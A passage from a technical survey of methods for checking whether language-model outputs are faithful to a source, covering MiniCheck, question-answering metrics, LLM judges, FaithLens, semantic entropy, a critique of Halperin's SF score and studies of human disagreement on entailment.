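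MiniCheck introduced training data that forces a model to combine sentences. The researchers took claims written by people and had GPT-3.5 split them into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only when read together, and then a document containing all the sentences. A new version of the document that left out one of these sentences was nearly identical but no longer supported the claim. A second procedure started from real documents. GPT-4 summarised a passage, the researchers deleted the passage's sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 determined which facts in the summary the remaining text still supported. Trained on these 14,000 examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset, a model with 770 million parameters checked claims nearly as well as GPT-4, at less than a 400th of the cost.

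MiniCheck still assumes that a single document contains all the support for a claim. It reports no need to relax this assumption for its test sets, but notes that those sets don't require evidence from widely separated places. MiniCheck also labels a claim "unsupported" whether the document contradicts it or leaves it open, so it can't distinguish the reversed finding in B from the stroke claim in C.

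### Numbers

Numbers are hard for all these methods because a checker may have to calculate before it can compare. In *QuanTemp* (2024), a collection of real-world numerical claims, comparisons between quantities were among the hardest to check. Splitting the claims there raised macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, by 31.6%. Some errors remained because the splitter had split claims too finely or not at all.

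A year later, *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found the opposite: breaking numerical claims into yes-or-no questions made the verdicts worse, because some of the questions led the model to reason about side issues. The two results are compatible because the later system already had the model reason through each claim several times, which covered its different aspects. The sub-questions distracted the model without covering much more. Splitting numerical claims is therefore worth testing with a current reasoning model, but it is a poor default.

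### Asking questions about both texts

Other checks compare answers to questions instead of using entailment models. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) introduced a measure called QAGS, which picks out names and noun phrases in a summary and generates questions that these answer. A second model answers up to 20 of these questions twice, once from the summary and once from the source. QAGS scores each pair of answers by the words they share and averages the results.

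In one of their examples, the summary of a rugby match report says that Kevin Sinfield scored his first try of the season. Asked who scored their first try of the season, the model answers "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the article. The mismatch shows exactly what went wrong, which an entailment probability alone doesn't.

The approach can miss the error in output B, because the error is in a verb and the questions are about nouns. A likely question is "By how much did the drug raise mean blood pressure?", and a model that reads the trial report carelessly may well answer "8 mmHg", which matches the answer from output B. Comparing answers by shared words also brings back the problem with paraphrase, because "the medicine" and "the drug" would count as different answers.

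*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) adds questions drawn from the source, to find what a summary leaves out. A trained model gives more weight to questions that human-written summaries usually answer. The final score is 2PR/(P + R), as in BERTScore, but here P is the agreement on questions from the summary, as in QAGS, and R is the weighted share of the source's questions that the summary can answer. Output E has a P of 1. If the trial report produces one question per sentence, all with equal weight, E answers one of the three, so R is 1/3 and the score is 0.5. QuestEval would therefore penalise E for omitting the side effects.

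It therefore measures two things at once. When Scialom and colleagues compared their scores with human ratings, the first part alone correlated at 0.47 with consistency with the source, and the full score at 0.42. Using the full score raised the correlation with relevance, which includes covering the important points, from 0.22 to 0.39. Studies of faithfulness should report the two parts separately. Both measures still appear in summarisation research, for instance in *QFS-Composer* (2026), which deals with less-resourced languages.

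### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted with the source, the claim and grading instructions. It generates its verdict as text. In the prompt from *Ragas*, the model receives the context and a numbered list of statements, and gives a brief explanation for each before answering "Yes" or "No". Because the explanation comes first, it is part of the input when the model computes the probability of each verdict.

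Es and colleagues compared this with two simpler prompts. They took 50 Wikipedia pages and had ChatGPT answer a question about each page twice, once with the page's introduction and once without. Two annotators chose the more faithful answer. The *Ragas* score matched their choice in 95% of cases. Asking ChatGPT to rate each answer from 0 to 10 gave 72%, with ties broken at random, and asking it which answer was better gave only 54%. The pairs were easy, since one answer in each was written without the introduction, so the 95% is weak evidence that the score catches subtle errors. But the large gap between the prompts shows how much a judge's performance depends on the form of the question.

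Judges usually work from a rubric, a list of labels with instructions for using them. The one in *Conformal Factuality Control* has four labels: supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual. Only "supported" counts in a claim's favour. Under such a rubric, B should come out as non-factual and the stroke claim in C as unverifiable. MiniCheck can't make that distinction. But the judge sees a reference answer as well as the retrieved evidence, so a claim might pass because it matches that answer, even if no document supports it. The label then measures something between faithfulness and correctness.

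D exposes a similar weakness. The claim that high blood pressure is a risk factor for stroke appears many times in a large model's training data, so the model may accept it from memory. A rubric for faithfulness has to instruct the judge to rely on the source alone, and that instruction may not always work. Es and colleagues also cite findings that judges are sensitive to the wording of the prompt and, when they compare answers, to the order of the answers.

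### FaithLens, a small judge trained to explain itself

FaithLens, which Si and colleagues released in December 2025, combines the low cost of a small checker with the written explanations of a judge. It is a version of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Given a document and a claim, it writes its reasoning, then an explanation for the user, then a label, "faithful" or "hallucinated". A claim counts as faithful if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the document.

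The training data came from public sets that an earlier detector, FactCG, had used, including data built with MiniCheck's two procedures. They had labels but no explanations. Si and colleagues had a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, write reasoning, an explanation and its own label for 35,554 examples, and then applied three filters:

- The first removed 14,258 examples in which DeepSeek's label differed from the original one.
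- The second removed 4,363 whose explanation didn't make the untrained Llama model more confident of the right label.
- The third kept the set varied. The team sorted the examples into ten clusters and took the most central one from each. It kept an example only if showing it to Llama made the right label more probable for at least five of those ten. This removed another 5,004.

The remaining 11,929 examples were used for ordinary training, in which the model learns to imitate the text. Another 16,714, many requiring several steps of inference, were used for reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different outputs and receives rewards. The two sets total 28,643 examples.

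During reinforcement learning, FaithLens produced seven responses to each example. A response earned one point for the right label, one for the right format, and one if its explanation led a "novice", the untrained Llama model, to the right label. An algorithm called GRPO then made the higher-scoring responses in each group more probable. The explanations got worse when the team used DeepSeek as the novice instead, apparently because a strong model can find the right label despite a bad explanation.

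The results below are macro-F1 scores out of 100. MiniCheck is a later version with 7 billion parameters.

| Task | FaithLens | GPT-5.2 | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 84.9 | 87.9 | 70.0 |
| News summaries (BBC) | 79.0 | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| Search engines' answers with citations | 89.4 | 88.6 | 85.6 |
| Answers to experts' questions | 79.6 | 82.6 | 72.9 |
| Answers to search queries, split into facts | 92.4 | 93.5 | 86.8 |
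| Long answers based on documents | 92.1 | 89.9 | 89.0 |
| Various tasks with retrieved text | 86.8 | 89.2 | 86.9 |
| Steps in chains of reasoning | 92.2 | 93.3 | 91.0 |
| Summaries of interviews | 85.1 | 85.4 | 74.3 |
| Summaries of meetings | 87.2 | 79.8 | 77.8 |
| Wikipedia claims and their cited sources | 85.6 | 87.8 | 85.9 |
| Claims that need up to four articles | 82.9 | 82.9 | 74.9 |
| Average | 86.4 | 86.1 | 80.7 |

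Si and colleagues say that FaithLens outperforms GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest model. Its average score is 0.3 points higher, but GPT-5.2 is ahead on seven of the 12 tasks and level on one. FaithLens's lead comes mostly from the meeting summaries and the BBC summaries. The team also gave GPT-5.2 no examples in its prompt. When they gave worked examples to two older models, GPT-4o's average rose from 76.1 to 82.5 and o1's from 76.8 to 85.1, so GPT-5.2 might well have overtaken FaithLens if it had been given examples too.

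The more convincing results are FaithLens's improvement over the untrained Llama model, which averaged 56.3, and its low price. Checking about 1,200 examples cost 10 cents with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. FaithLens's average fell to 81.2 without the filters, to 82.6 without reinforcement learning, and to 85.7 when only the reward for explanations was left out.

Three students compared FaithLens's explanations with GPT-4o's on 120 examples. They preferred FaithLens for informativeness in 47% and GPT-4o in 12%, with the rest tied. GPT-4o did slightly better on readability. The reward favours explanations that lead another model to the right label, but it doesn't test whether they reflect how FaithLens reached its own verdict, the other sense of "faithful" from the first section.

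### Combining the verdicts

Verdicts can also be combined using stricter rules than the share of supported claims. One gives the output the label of its worst claim, and the strictest fails the whole output if any claim lacks support. Here are the five example outputs under each rule, with B counted as a single claim.

| Output | Share supported | Worst claim | Whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, paraphrase | 1 | supported | pass |
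| B, reversed finding | 0 | contradicted | fail |
| C, adds "prevents strokes" | 1/2 | not in the source | fail |
| D, adds a textbook fact | 1/2 | not in the source | fail |
| E, omits the side effects | 1 | supported | pass |

None of the three rules distinguishes C from D, even though C could mislead a patient and both of D's claims are true. All three rules give E a perfect result because they check only the claims in the output, not what it omits.

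The rules for combining claim verdicts into one score differ most for long outputs. Under averaging, a summary with 19 supported claims and one unsupported claim, that the drug prevents strokes, scores 0.95. A developer could raise the score further by padding the summary with trivial statements from the source. SummaC and AlignScore share this weakness because they average over sentences. The strictest rule, which fails an output if any claim fails, would catch the stroke claim, but it also makes the checker's mistakes accumulate. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, a faithful output with 20 claims passes only 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). *DecMetrics* (2025) attributes a slight drop in its checkers' performance to such a rule, because splitting produced minor claims that were hard to verify, and a single one was enough to fail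 the original statement.

Hu and colleagues' detector rejects an output if the share of flagged fragments exceeds an adjustable threshold, α. With α at zero, a single flagged fragment is enough for rejection. With α at 0.1, an output of 20 fragments can contain two flagged ones and still pass. They suggest choosing α according to how reliable the model needs to be, but every flagged fragment counts equally towards the share, whether it contains a wrong dose or a wrong date.

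Combining verdicts by majority vote would be a poor choice for medical or legal text, since two harmless claims would outvote one dangerous one. *CREDENCE* (2026), a paper on splitting claims for fact-checking, gives conflicting rules for this step. One passage says that a compound claim takes the majority label of its parts. Another says that the verdict is not a majority vote and that a single refuted part refutes the whole. If two parts are supported and one is refuted, the first rule gives "supported" and the second "refuted".

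### The same steps with an encyclopedia as the source

The best-known supported-claims score, FActScore, measures factuality. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had language models write biographies and checked every claim against Wikipedia. The steps and formula are the same as above, but the models hadn't received the Wikipedia pages as a source to follow, so the score estimates how much of what a model writes from memory, or from its own web search, is true.

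Output D scores 1/2 against the trial report, where its claim about the drug passes and its claim about risk factors fails. It would also score 1/2 against an encyclopedia with no entry on the trial, but there only the claim about risk factors would pass.

Min and colleagues collected biographies of 183 people written by three systems, and human annotators split them into claims and checked each one. On average, the supported share of claims was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity, which could search the web. These systems are long outdated, but the results show why claims became the usual unit. A sentence from ChatGPT contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Claims near the end of a biography were wrong more often than those near the start. The team then automated the procedure, and its estimates of each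 system's score came within 2 percentage points of the human ones.

The score assumes that nobody could dispute whether the reference supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the reference doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, makes the same assumptions. Min and colleagues chose biographies because the assumptions hold reasonably well for them, though not perfectly. When they examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims, seven had been marked unsupported because Wikipedia didn't mention something that it presumably would have if it were true, such as an actor's donations to charity. Another three were annotators' mistakes. The score also ignores prompts that a model declines to answer, so a system can improve its result by answering fewer prompts.

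Medical answers fit the assumptions less well because much of their advice depends on the patient. *MedScore* (2025) adapts the splitting step to such answers and finds that the score depends heavily on the verification method.

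## Can faithfulness be computed from distributions over meanings?

Every check in the last section relies on an entailment model, an LLM judge or a person to decide whether the source supports a claim. Two other approaches try to avoid both these judgments and labelled examples of errors. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question several times. The SF score, which Igor Halperin of Fidelity Investments proposed in December 2025, uses the mix of topics in a question, a source and an answer. Neither measures faithfulness, because semantic entropy measures consistency and the SF score, as Halperin defines it, compares the answer only with the question, not with the source.

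### How semantic entropy works

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced the method, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, made it widely known. It has three steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times, usually ten, picking its tokens partly at random.
2. An entailment model or a language model sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each entails the other.
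3. The software computes the entropy of the groups.

If a share $p_k$ of the answers falls into group k, the semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

This is the formula for token entropy with meanings in place of tokens, so it no longer matters whether the model writes "lowered" or "reduced". The sorting takes the question into account. "Paris" entails nothing by itself, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as a full sentence. (The formula above is the "discrete" version, which needs only the text of the answers. The original version also weights each answer by its token probabilities, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well.)

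Suppose a model has the trial report and answers the question "What did the drug do to mean blood pressure?" ten times. With natural logarithms, which give entropy in units called nats, some possible results are:

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 10 "lowered it" | 0 |
| 10 "raised it" | 0 |
| 7 "lowered it", 2 "raised it", 1 "no effect" | 0.80 |
| 7 "raised it", 2 "lowered it", 1 "no effect" | 0.80 |
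| 10 answers with ten different meanings | 2.30 |

The score depends only on the sizes of the groups, so the report affects it only through what the model writes. A model that misreads the report the same way every time gets a perfect score, and groups of seven, two and one score 0.80 whether the seven are right or wrong.

### Consistent errors and harmless variety

Farquhar and colleagues are clear about this limit. Their target is what they call "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. Errors that a model repeats consistently, perhaps because its training data contain a common misconception, are outside the method's scope. (The word is already shifting. *What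 Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for errors that recur however the question is phrased, which is nearly the opposite.)

Semantic entropy would probably miss the error in output C, because ten answers that all add the same unsupported claim about strokes have an entropy of zero.

The method can also wrongly flag correct answers, because a question can have several. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, for which 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all accepted, depending on the jurisdiction. Answers can also differ only in detail. When a model dated the launch of a television service once to "1998" and twice to "1 October 1998", the method of Farquhar and colleagues put these in separate groups, since the year doesn't entail the day, and wrongly flagged the answer. The problem is worse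 for summaries, where one faithful summary of the clinical trial might mention only blood pressure and another only the side effects. These count as two meanings because neither entails the other.

For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues therefore split the output into claims. A language model writes questions that each claim could answer, the original model answers each question three times, and they compute the entropy of those answers together with the claim. They tested this on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, and the method detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

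*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a more direct version. It takes 25 new outputs, classifies each one as entailing, contradicting or leaving open the claim under test, and computes the entropy of these labels. The entropy is zero when all 25 outputs contradict the claim, just as it is when all 25 entail it, so a detector based on this version needs to consider the most common label as well as the entropy.

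### The original results and cheaper estimates

In the 2024 tests, six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families answered questions from five datasets. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers. Entropy computed from whole token sequences, without grouping by meaning, had an AUROC of 0.691, so the grouping improved detection. A classifier trained on the models' internal states had an AUROC of 0.687.

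However, these results concern factuality. Some of the datasets include passages that contain the answers, but Farquhar and colleagues withheld them because models that could see the passages made too few mistakes to study. The models answered from memory, with no source to be faithful to, so the experiment doesn't measure how well semantic entropy detects departures from a document.

Much of the later work has tried to reduce the computation required, because sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much as generating one. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether semantic entropy would be high or low. To build the training set, they sampled ten answers to each question and computed the entropy, so they didn't need to label answers as right or wrong. Once trained, the classifier needs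 only one answer, and it can even make a prediction before the model starts writing. It was less accurate than sampling, but it generalized to new kinds of questions better than classifiers trained directly on correctness.

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) keeps the sampling but uses fewer answers. Its estimator starts with a prior over how many different meanings a question is likely to produce and updates it after each answer. Sampling stops when the estimate is precise enough, so harder questions get more samples. The method matched the original's detection quality with 59% of the samples. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) also corrects for meanings that a small sample misses, and *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) instead trains the model to vary its answers more.

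The cheaper estimators make it more practical to measure consistency, but they don't bring in the source.

### Semantic entropy on tasks with a source

Two benchmarks from 2026 come closer to testing faithfulness. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, two of which consist of answers based on retrieved documents (RAGTruth) and summaries of BBC articles (XSum). The table gives the AUROC range across four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

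| Detector | Answers from documents | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.51–0.61 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Perplexity | 0.62–0.74 | 0.54–0.64 |
| Entailment between the output and new samples | 0.61–0.71 | 0.59–0.70 |
| MIND, trained on internal states | 0.63–0.84 | 0.59–0.67 |

Semantic entropy was barely better than guessing on either task, and perplexity, which needs only one output, beat it for every model on the retrieved documents. Li and colleagues used five samples per question instead of ten, which may have lowered semantic entropy's scores slightly, and GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels. But no detector reached an AUROC above 0.70 on the summaries. On the retrieved documents, the classifiers of Kossen and colleagues, which need little compute, unexpectedly scored 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B, where semantic entropy scored 0.51. They scored lower than semantic entropy for the other three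 models. These classifiers were trained to predict semantic entropy, so the one that beat it has presumably picked up some other sign of error.

Pawar and colleagues tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on seven datasets. They counted how often all the sampled answers to a question fell into a single group, which makes the entropy zero. This happened for 39% of the questions on which models hallucinated in the dataset of ambiguous questions, and for 99% in a set of financial summaries. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49 on the financial summaries and 0.48 on questions about short passages, which is no better than chance (0.5).

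Some of this failure comes from how Pawar and colleagues grouped the answers. They used embedding similarity instead of entailment, and they had filled the financial texts with near-identical company names and figures. Two summaries that differ in one figure have very similar embeddings, so the method can put them in the same group even though they contradict each other. A variant that uses the similarity scores directly, without grouping, reached 0.75 on the same summaries with GPT-5.4, but only 0.47 with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The test is worth repeating with entailment before anyone attributes the whole failure to the models' consistency.

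Their most dependable detector, a classifier that combines semantic entropy with token probabilities, ranked first or joint first in 11 of 26 comparisons. But it needs labelled errors from the task at hand, and the main attraction of the approach was that it didn't need them. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a smaller study of 600 answers from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, found that semantic entropy was on the whole higher for correct answers than for hallucinated ones.

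High semantic entropy can still be a reason to send an answer to a reviewer, if someone has checked that it predicts errors for that model and task, but low semantic entropy doesn't show that the source supports the answer.

### Halperin's SF score

Halperin (2025), in *Semantic Faithfulness and Entropy Production Measures to Tame Your LLM Demons*, objects that semantic entropy does not account for the complexity of the source. His semantic faithfulness (SF) score is meant to fix this by including the question, the source and the answer in one calculation. It needs no reference answer or access to the model's internals.

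The first step comes from Halperin's earlier "semantic divergence metrics". Software turns every sentence of the three texts into an embedding and clusters the embeddings into N topics. It then calculates the share of each text's sentences that falls under each topic. The results are three lists of shares, $p^{c}$ for the source (he calls it the context), $p^{q}$ for the question and $p^{a}$ for the answer. If half of a question's sentences are about side effects, that topic has a share of 0.5 in $p^{q}$.

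The second step introduces two tables of numbers, the matrices A and Q. The entry $A_{ij}$ is the fraction of source topic i that turns into topic j in the answer, and $Q_{ij}$ is the fraction that turns into topic j in the question. Each row must add up to 1, and the matrices must reproduce the observed shares:

$$\sum_i p^{c}_i A_{ij} = p^{a}_j \qquad \sum_i p^{c}_i Q_{ij} = p^{q}_j$$

In Halperin's approach, the matrix Q represents what the question asks the model to do with the source, and the matrix A represents what the model did. A faithful answer should transform the source's topics in the way the question asks, so Q and A should be similar.

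Many pairs of matrices satisfy these conditions. Halperin chooses the pair that differ least, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the two are identical, and infinite if the first gives any weight to something that the second rules out. The divergence between the matrices is

$$D(A \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i p^{c}_i \sum_j A_{ij} \log\frac{A_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}$$

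and the score is

$$SF = \frac{1}{1 + D_{\min}}$$

where $D_{\min}$ is the smallest D that the conditions allow. To find it, the algorithm holds Q fixed and improves A, then holds A fixed and improves Q, and repeats until D stops falling. A score of 1 means that the matrices can be made identical.

### The NVIDIA experiment

Halperin tested the score on ten combinations of question, source and answer. All ten used the same source, a section of about 60,000 characters on risks in an annual report by the chipmaker NVIDIA. Five questions paraphrased a broad question about the company's risks, and five paraphrased a narrower one about its competitors. The paper names both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model that wrote the answers. The clustering produced 23 topics.

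The scores ranged from 0.472 to 0.577, with averages of 0.509 for the broad questions and 0.503 for the narrow ones. Nobody labelled the ten answers as faithful or unfaithful, so we can't tell whether the more faithful answers scored higher.

The only comparison with a known error comes from a separate run. Halperin took the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to the broad question, with SF scores of 0.324 and 0.250, and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge them. It gave both answers 9 out of 10 on all four criteria, including faithfulness. But the answer with the lower SF score had invented the labels "Customers A, B, and C" for three large customers that the source mentions without naming. The judge had picked out this phrase as distinctive but did not object to it. Halperin concludes that the SF score detected a hallucination that the judge missed.

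One pair can't support that conclusion. The lower-scoring answer was also longer and had extra material on cybersecurity and the company's long-term prospects, which changes its mix of topics far more than a few invented letters would. Some readers might not count the letters as an invention, since they are obviously placeholders. Halperin mentions other experiments in which the judge sometimes agreed with the SF ranking, but gives no counts.

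The scores also varied a lot between runs. The better answer of the pair scored 0.324, which is 0.148 below the lowest score in the main run, even though the question type and source were the same. That gap is twice the difference between the two answers' scores. Halperin attributes it to random initialisation, but he also shows that the minimum of D doesn't depend on where the algorithm starts. The change must therefore have come from different answers, a different clustering or an optimisation that didn't finish.

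### Why the source drops out

The formula has a more serious problem. $D_{\min}$ has a simple closed form that doesn't contain the source. Halperin doesn't mention this form, but it follows from his definitions in a few lines.

Take a single topic j and multiply both parts of the fraction inside the logarithm by $p^{c}_i$, which changes nothing. The log-sum inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that pooling such terms before taking the logarithm can't increase the total:

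$$\sum_i p^{c}_i A_{ij} \log\frac{p^{c}_i A_{ij}}{p^{c}_i Q_{ij}} \;\ge\; \Big(\sum_i p^{c}_i A_{ij}\Big)\log\frac{\sum_i p^{c}_i A_{ij}}{\sum_i p^{c}_i Q_{ij}} = p^{a}_j \log\frac{p^{a}_j}{p^{q}_j}$$

The last step uses Halperin's two conditions. Adding up over all topics gives

$$D(A \,\|\, Q) \;\ge\; \sum_j p^{a}_j \log\frac{p^{a}_j}{p^{q}_j} = \mathrm{KL}(p^{a} \,\|\, p^{q})$$

So D can never be smaller than the divergence of the answer's topics from the question's. It can always be equal to it, though. Let every row of A be the list $p^{a}$, and every row of Q the list $p^{q}$. The rows add up to 1, and a weighted average of identical rows is the same row whatever the weights, so both conditions hold for any source. The score is therefore

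$$SF = \frac{1}{1 + \mathrm{KL}(p^{a} \,\|\, p^{q})}$$

Here is an example with two topics, blood pressure and side effects. The question has one sentence on each, so $p^{q}$ is (0.5, 0.5). The answer has three sentences on blood pressure and one on side effects, so $p^{a}$ is (0.75, 0.25). The best matrices are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.75 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix} \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

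and D is 0.75 log 1.5 + 0.25 log 0.5, or 0.131 with natural logarithms, which gives a score of 0.88. If 90% of the source is about blood pressure, the score is 0.88. If 10% of it is, the score is still 0.88. The source can affect the result only indirectly, because its sentences help to determine where the clustering draws the boundaries between topics.

This leads to strange scores. An answer that merely repeats the question gets a perfect 1. Suppose the question is only about blood pressure, and the clustering has separate topics for blood pressure, side effects and stroke. Outputs A, B and E, each a single sentence about blood pressure, all score 1, even though B reverses the finding. But an answer that correctly adds that two patients had severe side effects scores 0, because it gives weight to a topic the question doesn't mention, which makes D infinite.

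A different version of the algorithm might avoid the problem, but the published one has no smoothing or penalty terms. Halperin mentions "added constraint penalties" only once, when he relates the score to his second measure. Penalties for missing the two conditions wouldn't help anyway, because identical rows give the smallest D for whatever shares the matrices produce. The source would matter only if the formula restricted which source topics could turn into which others, for example by penalizing the change from a sentence about side effects to one about competitors.

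The published numbers also don't seem to match the definition. One broad question has a topic entropy of exactly 2 bits, which suggests that its few sentences cover only four or five topics. Its answer has an entropy of 3.864 bits, which requires at least 15 topics. The answer would then cover about ten topics that the question doesn't, so its score should be 0, but Halperin reports 0.477. His code probably does something that the paper doesn't describe, such as adding a small amount to every topic's share. In that case, the scores depend partly on how much it adds.

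The closed form would also explain one of Halperin's findings. Questions that covered more topics got higher scores (a correlation of 0.695 over the ten cases), and he suggests that prompt writers should use broad, structured questions. But the answers were all long and covered many topics, so a broad question would score higher simply because it resembles them more. His earlier metrics included the divergence between answer and question as a rule of thumb, along with other terms whose weights the user had to choose. The optimisation in the new paper removes those weights but apparently returns to the same divergence.

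### Entropy production

Halperin's second measure, semantic entropy production, is based on a measure from physics of how irreversible a process is. He treats the step from the source's topics to the answer's topics as such a process and compares its probabilities with those of the reverse step. A noisy, hallucinated answer should be harder to reverse. Nobody can observe the reverse step, so he chooses the reverse matrix that minimizes entropy production and reports that minimum. His ten values range from 0.076 to 0.771 bits and tend to be lower when the SF score is higher.

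This minimum has a similar flaw, because the smallest possible entropy production is zero for every answer, faithful or not. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a piece of the answer on topic j came from source topic i, which is $p^{c}_i A_{ij} / p^{a}_j$. A reverse matrix with these entries meets all of Halperin's conditions and makes the forward and reverse probabilities exactly equal, which brings entropy production to zero. The positive values in the paper must come from something else, perhaps an optimisation that stopped early or a difference between the code and the formulas.

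### What a convincing validation would need

A simple way to test a faithfulness score is to change the source while keeping the question and answer the same. If we edit the trial report to say that the drug raised blood pressure, output A becomes unfaithful and its score should fall sharply. Under the formula above, the SF score would stay the same unless the edit changed the clustering.

A second test would use pairs like A and B, where the source stays fixed and the answer's meaning flips. Any method that sorts sentences into topics will struggle with these pairs, because embeddings separate opposites poorly and the "raised" and "lowered" sentences will usually fall under the same topic. Even a formula that used the source properly would then miss the reversal, because the sorting would already have removed the error from the data.

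A score that passed both tests would then need to be checked against a large set of outputs, from many sources, that people had labelled without seeing the scores. Ten answers about one company's risks are far too few, and Halperin lists larger and more varied datasets as future work. The score should also beat simple alternatives on the same outputs. One is answer length, since it did so well against ROUGE's labels. Another is a method in *The Semantic Illusion* (2025), a paper on the limits of detecting hallucinations with embeddings. Like SummaC, the method uses an entailment model to find the best support for each sentence, but it scores the answer by its least supported sentence. It takes little compute and does use the source.

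Finally, the whole procedure should be repeated several times with new clusterings and random seeds. In Halperin's experiment, the two answers' scores differed by 0.074, but scores shifted by at least twice that from one session to the next. Users can't reliably reject answers below a fixed score unless the same answer gets about the same score every time.

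## Why do careful readers disagree about whether a text is faithful?

Testing a faithfulness score requires outputs that people have already labelled, but people often label the same output differently. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness or fatigue, but much of it remains among attentive readers because the phrase "supported by the source" leaves questions open, such as what a reader may take for granted and whether a misleading omission counts as unfaithful.

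### The typical reader

The usual working definition of entailment comes from a series of software competitions that the research network PASCAL started in 2005. *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006) says that a text T entails a hypothesis H if someone who reads T would typically infer "that H is most likely true". An earlier version, in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), defines entailment by what people can infer from T's meaning "as would typically be interpreted by people". *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* still used the 2006 wording. Under these definitions, whether T entails H depends on who typically reads T.

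Dagan and colleagues had two people judge each pair of texts, and the two agreed on about 80% of the pairs. The organisers discarded the rest, and one of them then removed another 13% of the original pairs because they seemed controversial. Outside teams that rejudged parts of the remaining data matched the official answers 91% to 96% of the time, but the organisers had already removed a third of the pairs, including all the known disputes.

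*Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) gives counterexamples to the definition. If a text says that John entered a raffle with a million tickets, any reader would infer that he most likely lost, but the text doesn't establish that he did. The words "most likely" could also allow the stroke claim in output C to count as entailed.

In their own definition, T entails H for a group if its typical members would be justified in inferring H from T. For chemists, "ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green" entails that FeSO₄·7H₂O is green, because they know the name and the formula refer to the same compound. This definition is an improvement because it requires an evaluator to say whether a medical summary is for patients or for doctors. But people can still disagree about which inferences are justified, and surveying readers would only show which inferences they make.

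### Do readers fall into camps?

The definition also assumes that a typical reader exists. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019) with 500 sentence pairs, 100 from each of five entailment datasets. They showed each pair to 50 people, who moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true". Removing unreliable raters left 496 pairs, with an average of 39 ratings each.

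They set aside ten ratings per pair and fitted the rest in two ways, with a single bell curve and with a mixture of several. If raters were only making random errors around one right answer, the single curve should predict the ten remaining ratings as well as the mixture does. It did for most pairs, but for 20% of pairs the mixture had a second curve with more than a fifth of the total weight. Where the two methods differed, the mixture usually predicted better. Raters disagreed, for example, about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful, and about whether "confess that" implies that the confession is true, a question that also comes up when a model summarises a police report.

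Giving raters more context did not reduce their disagreement. In a smaller experiment, raters judged pairs of single words, then the sentences containing them, then a sentence against a whole paragraph. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski warn that paragraphs are more tiring to read. Fatigue may well explain the last increase, because their measure of how far raters split into separate camps rose between words and sentences but hardly changed between sentences and paragraphs.

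*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, which has 100 new labels for each of 3,113 pairs from two large entailment datasets, SNLI and MNLI. About 40% of applicants failed an entry test of five easy pairs. The team also mixed easy pairs into the main task and blocked anyone who got too many wrong.

For one pair of sentences, annotators had to judge whether a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators said the first sentence entails the second, but 93 of the 100 new ones said it leaves the matter open. The new annotators split 50 to 50 on another pair, about whether a person gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety".

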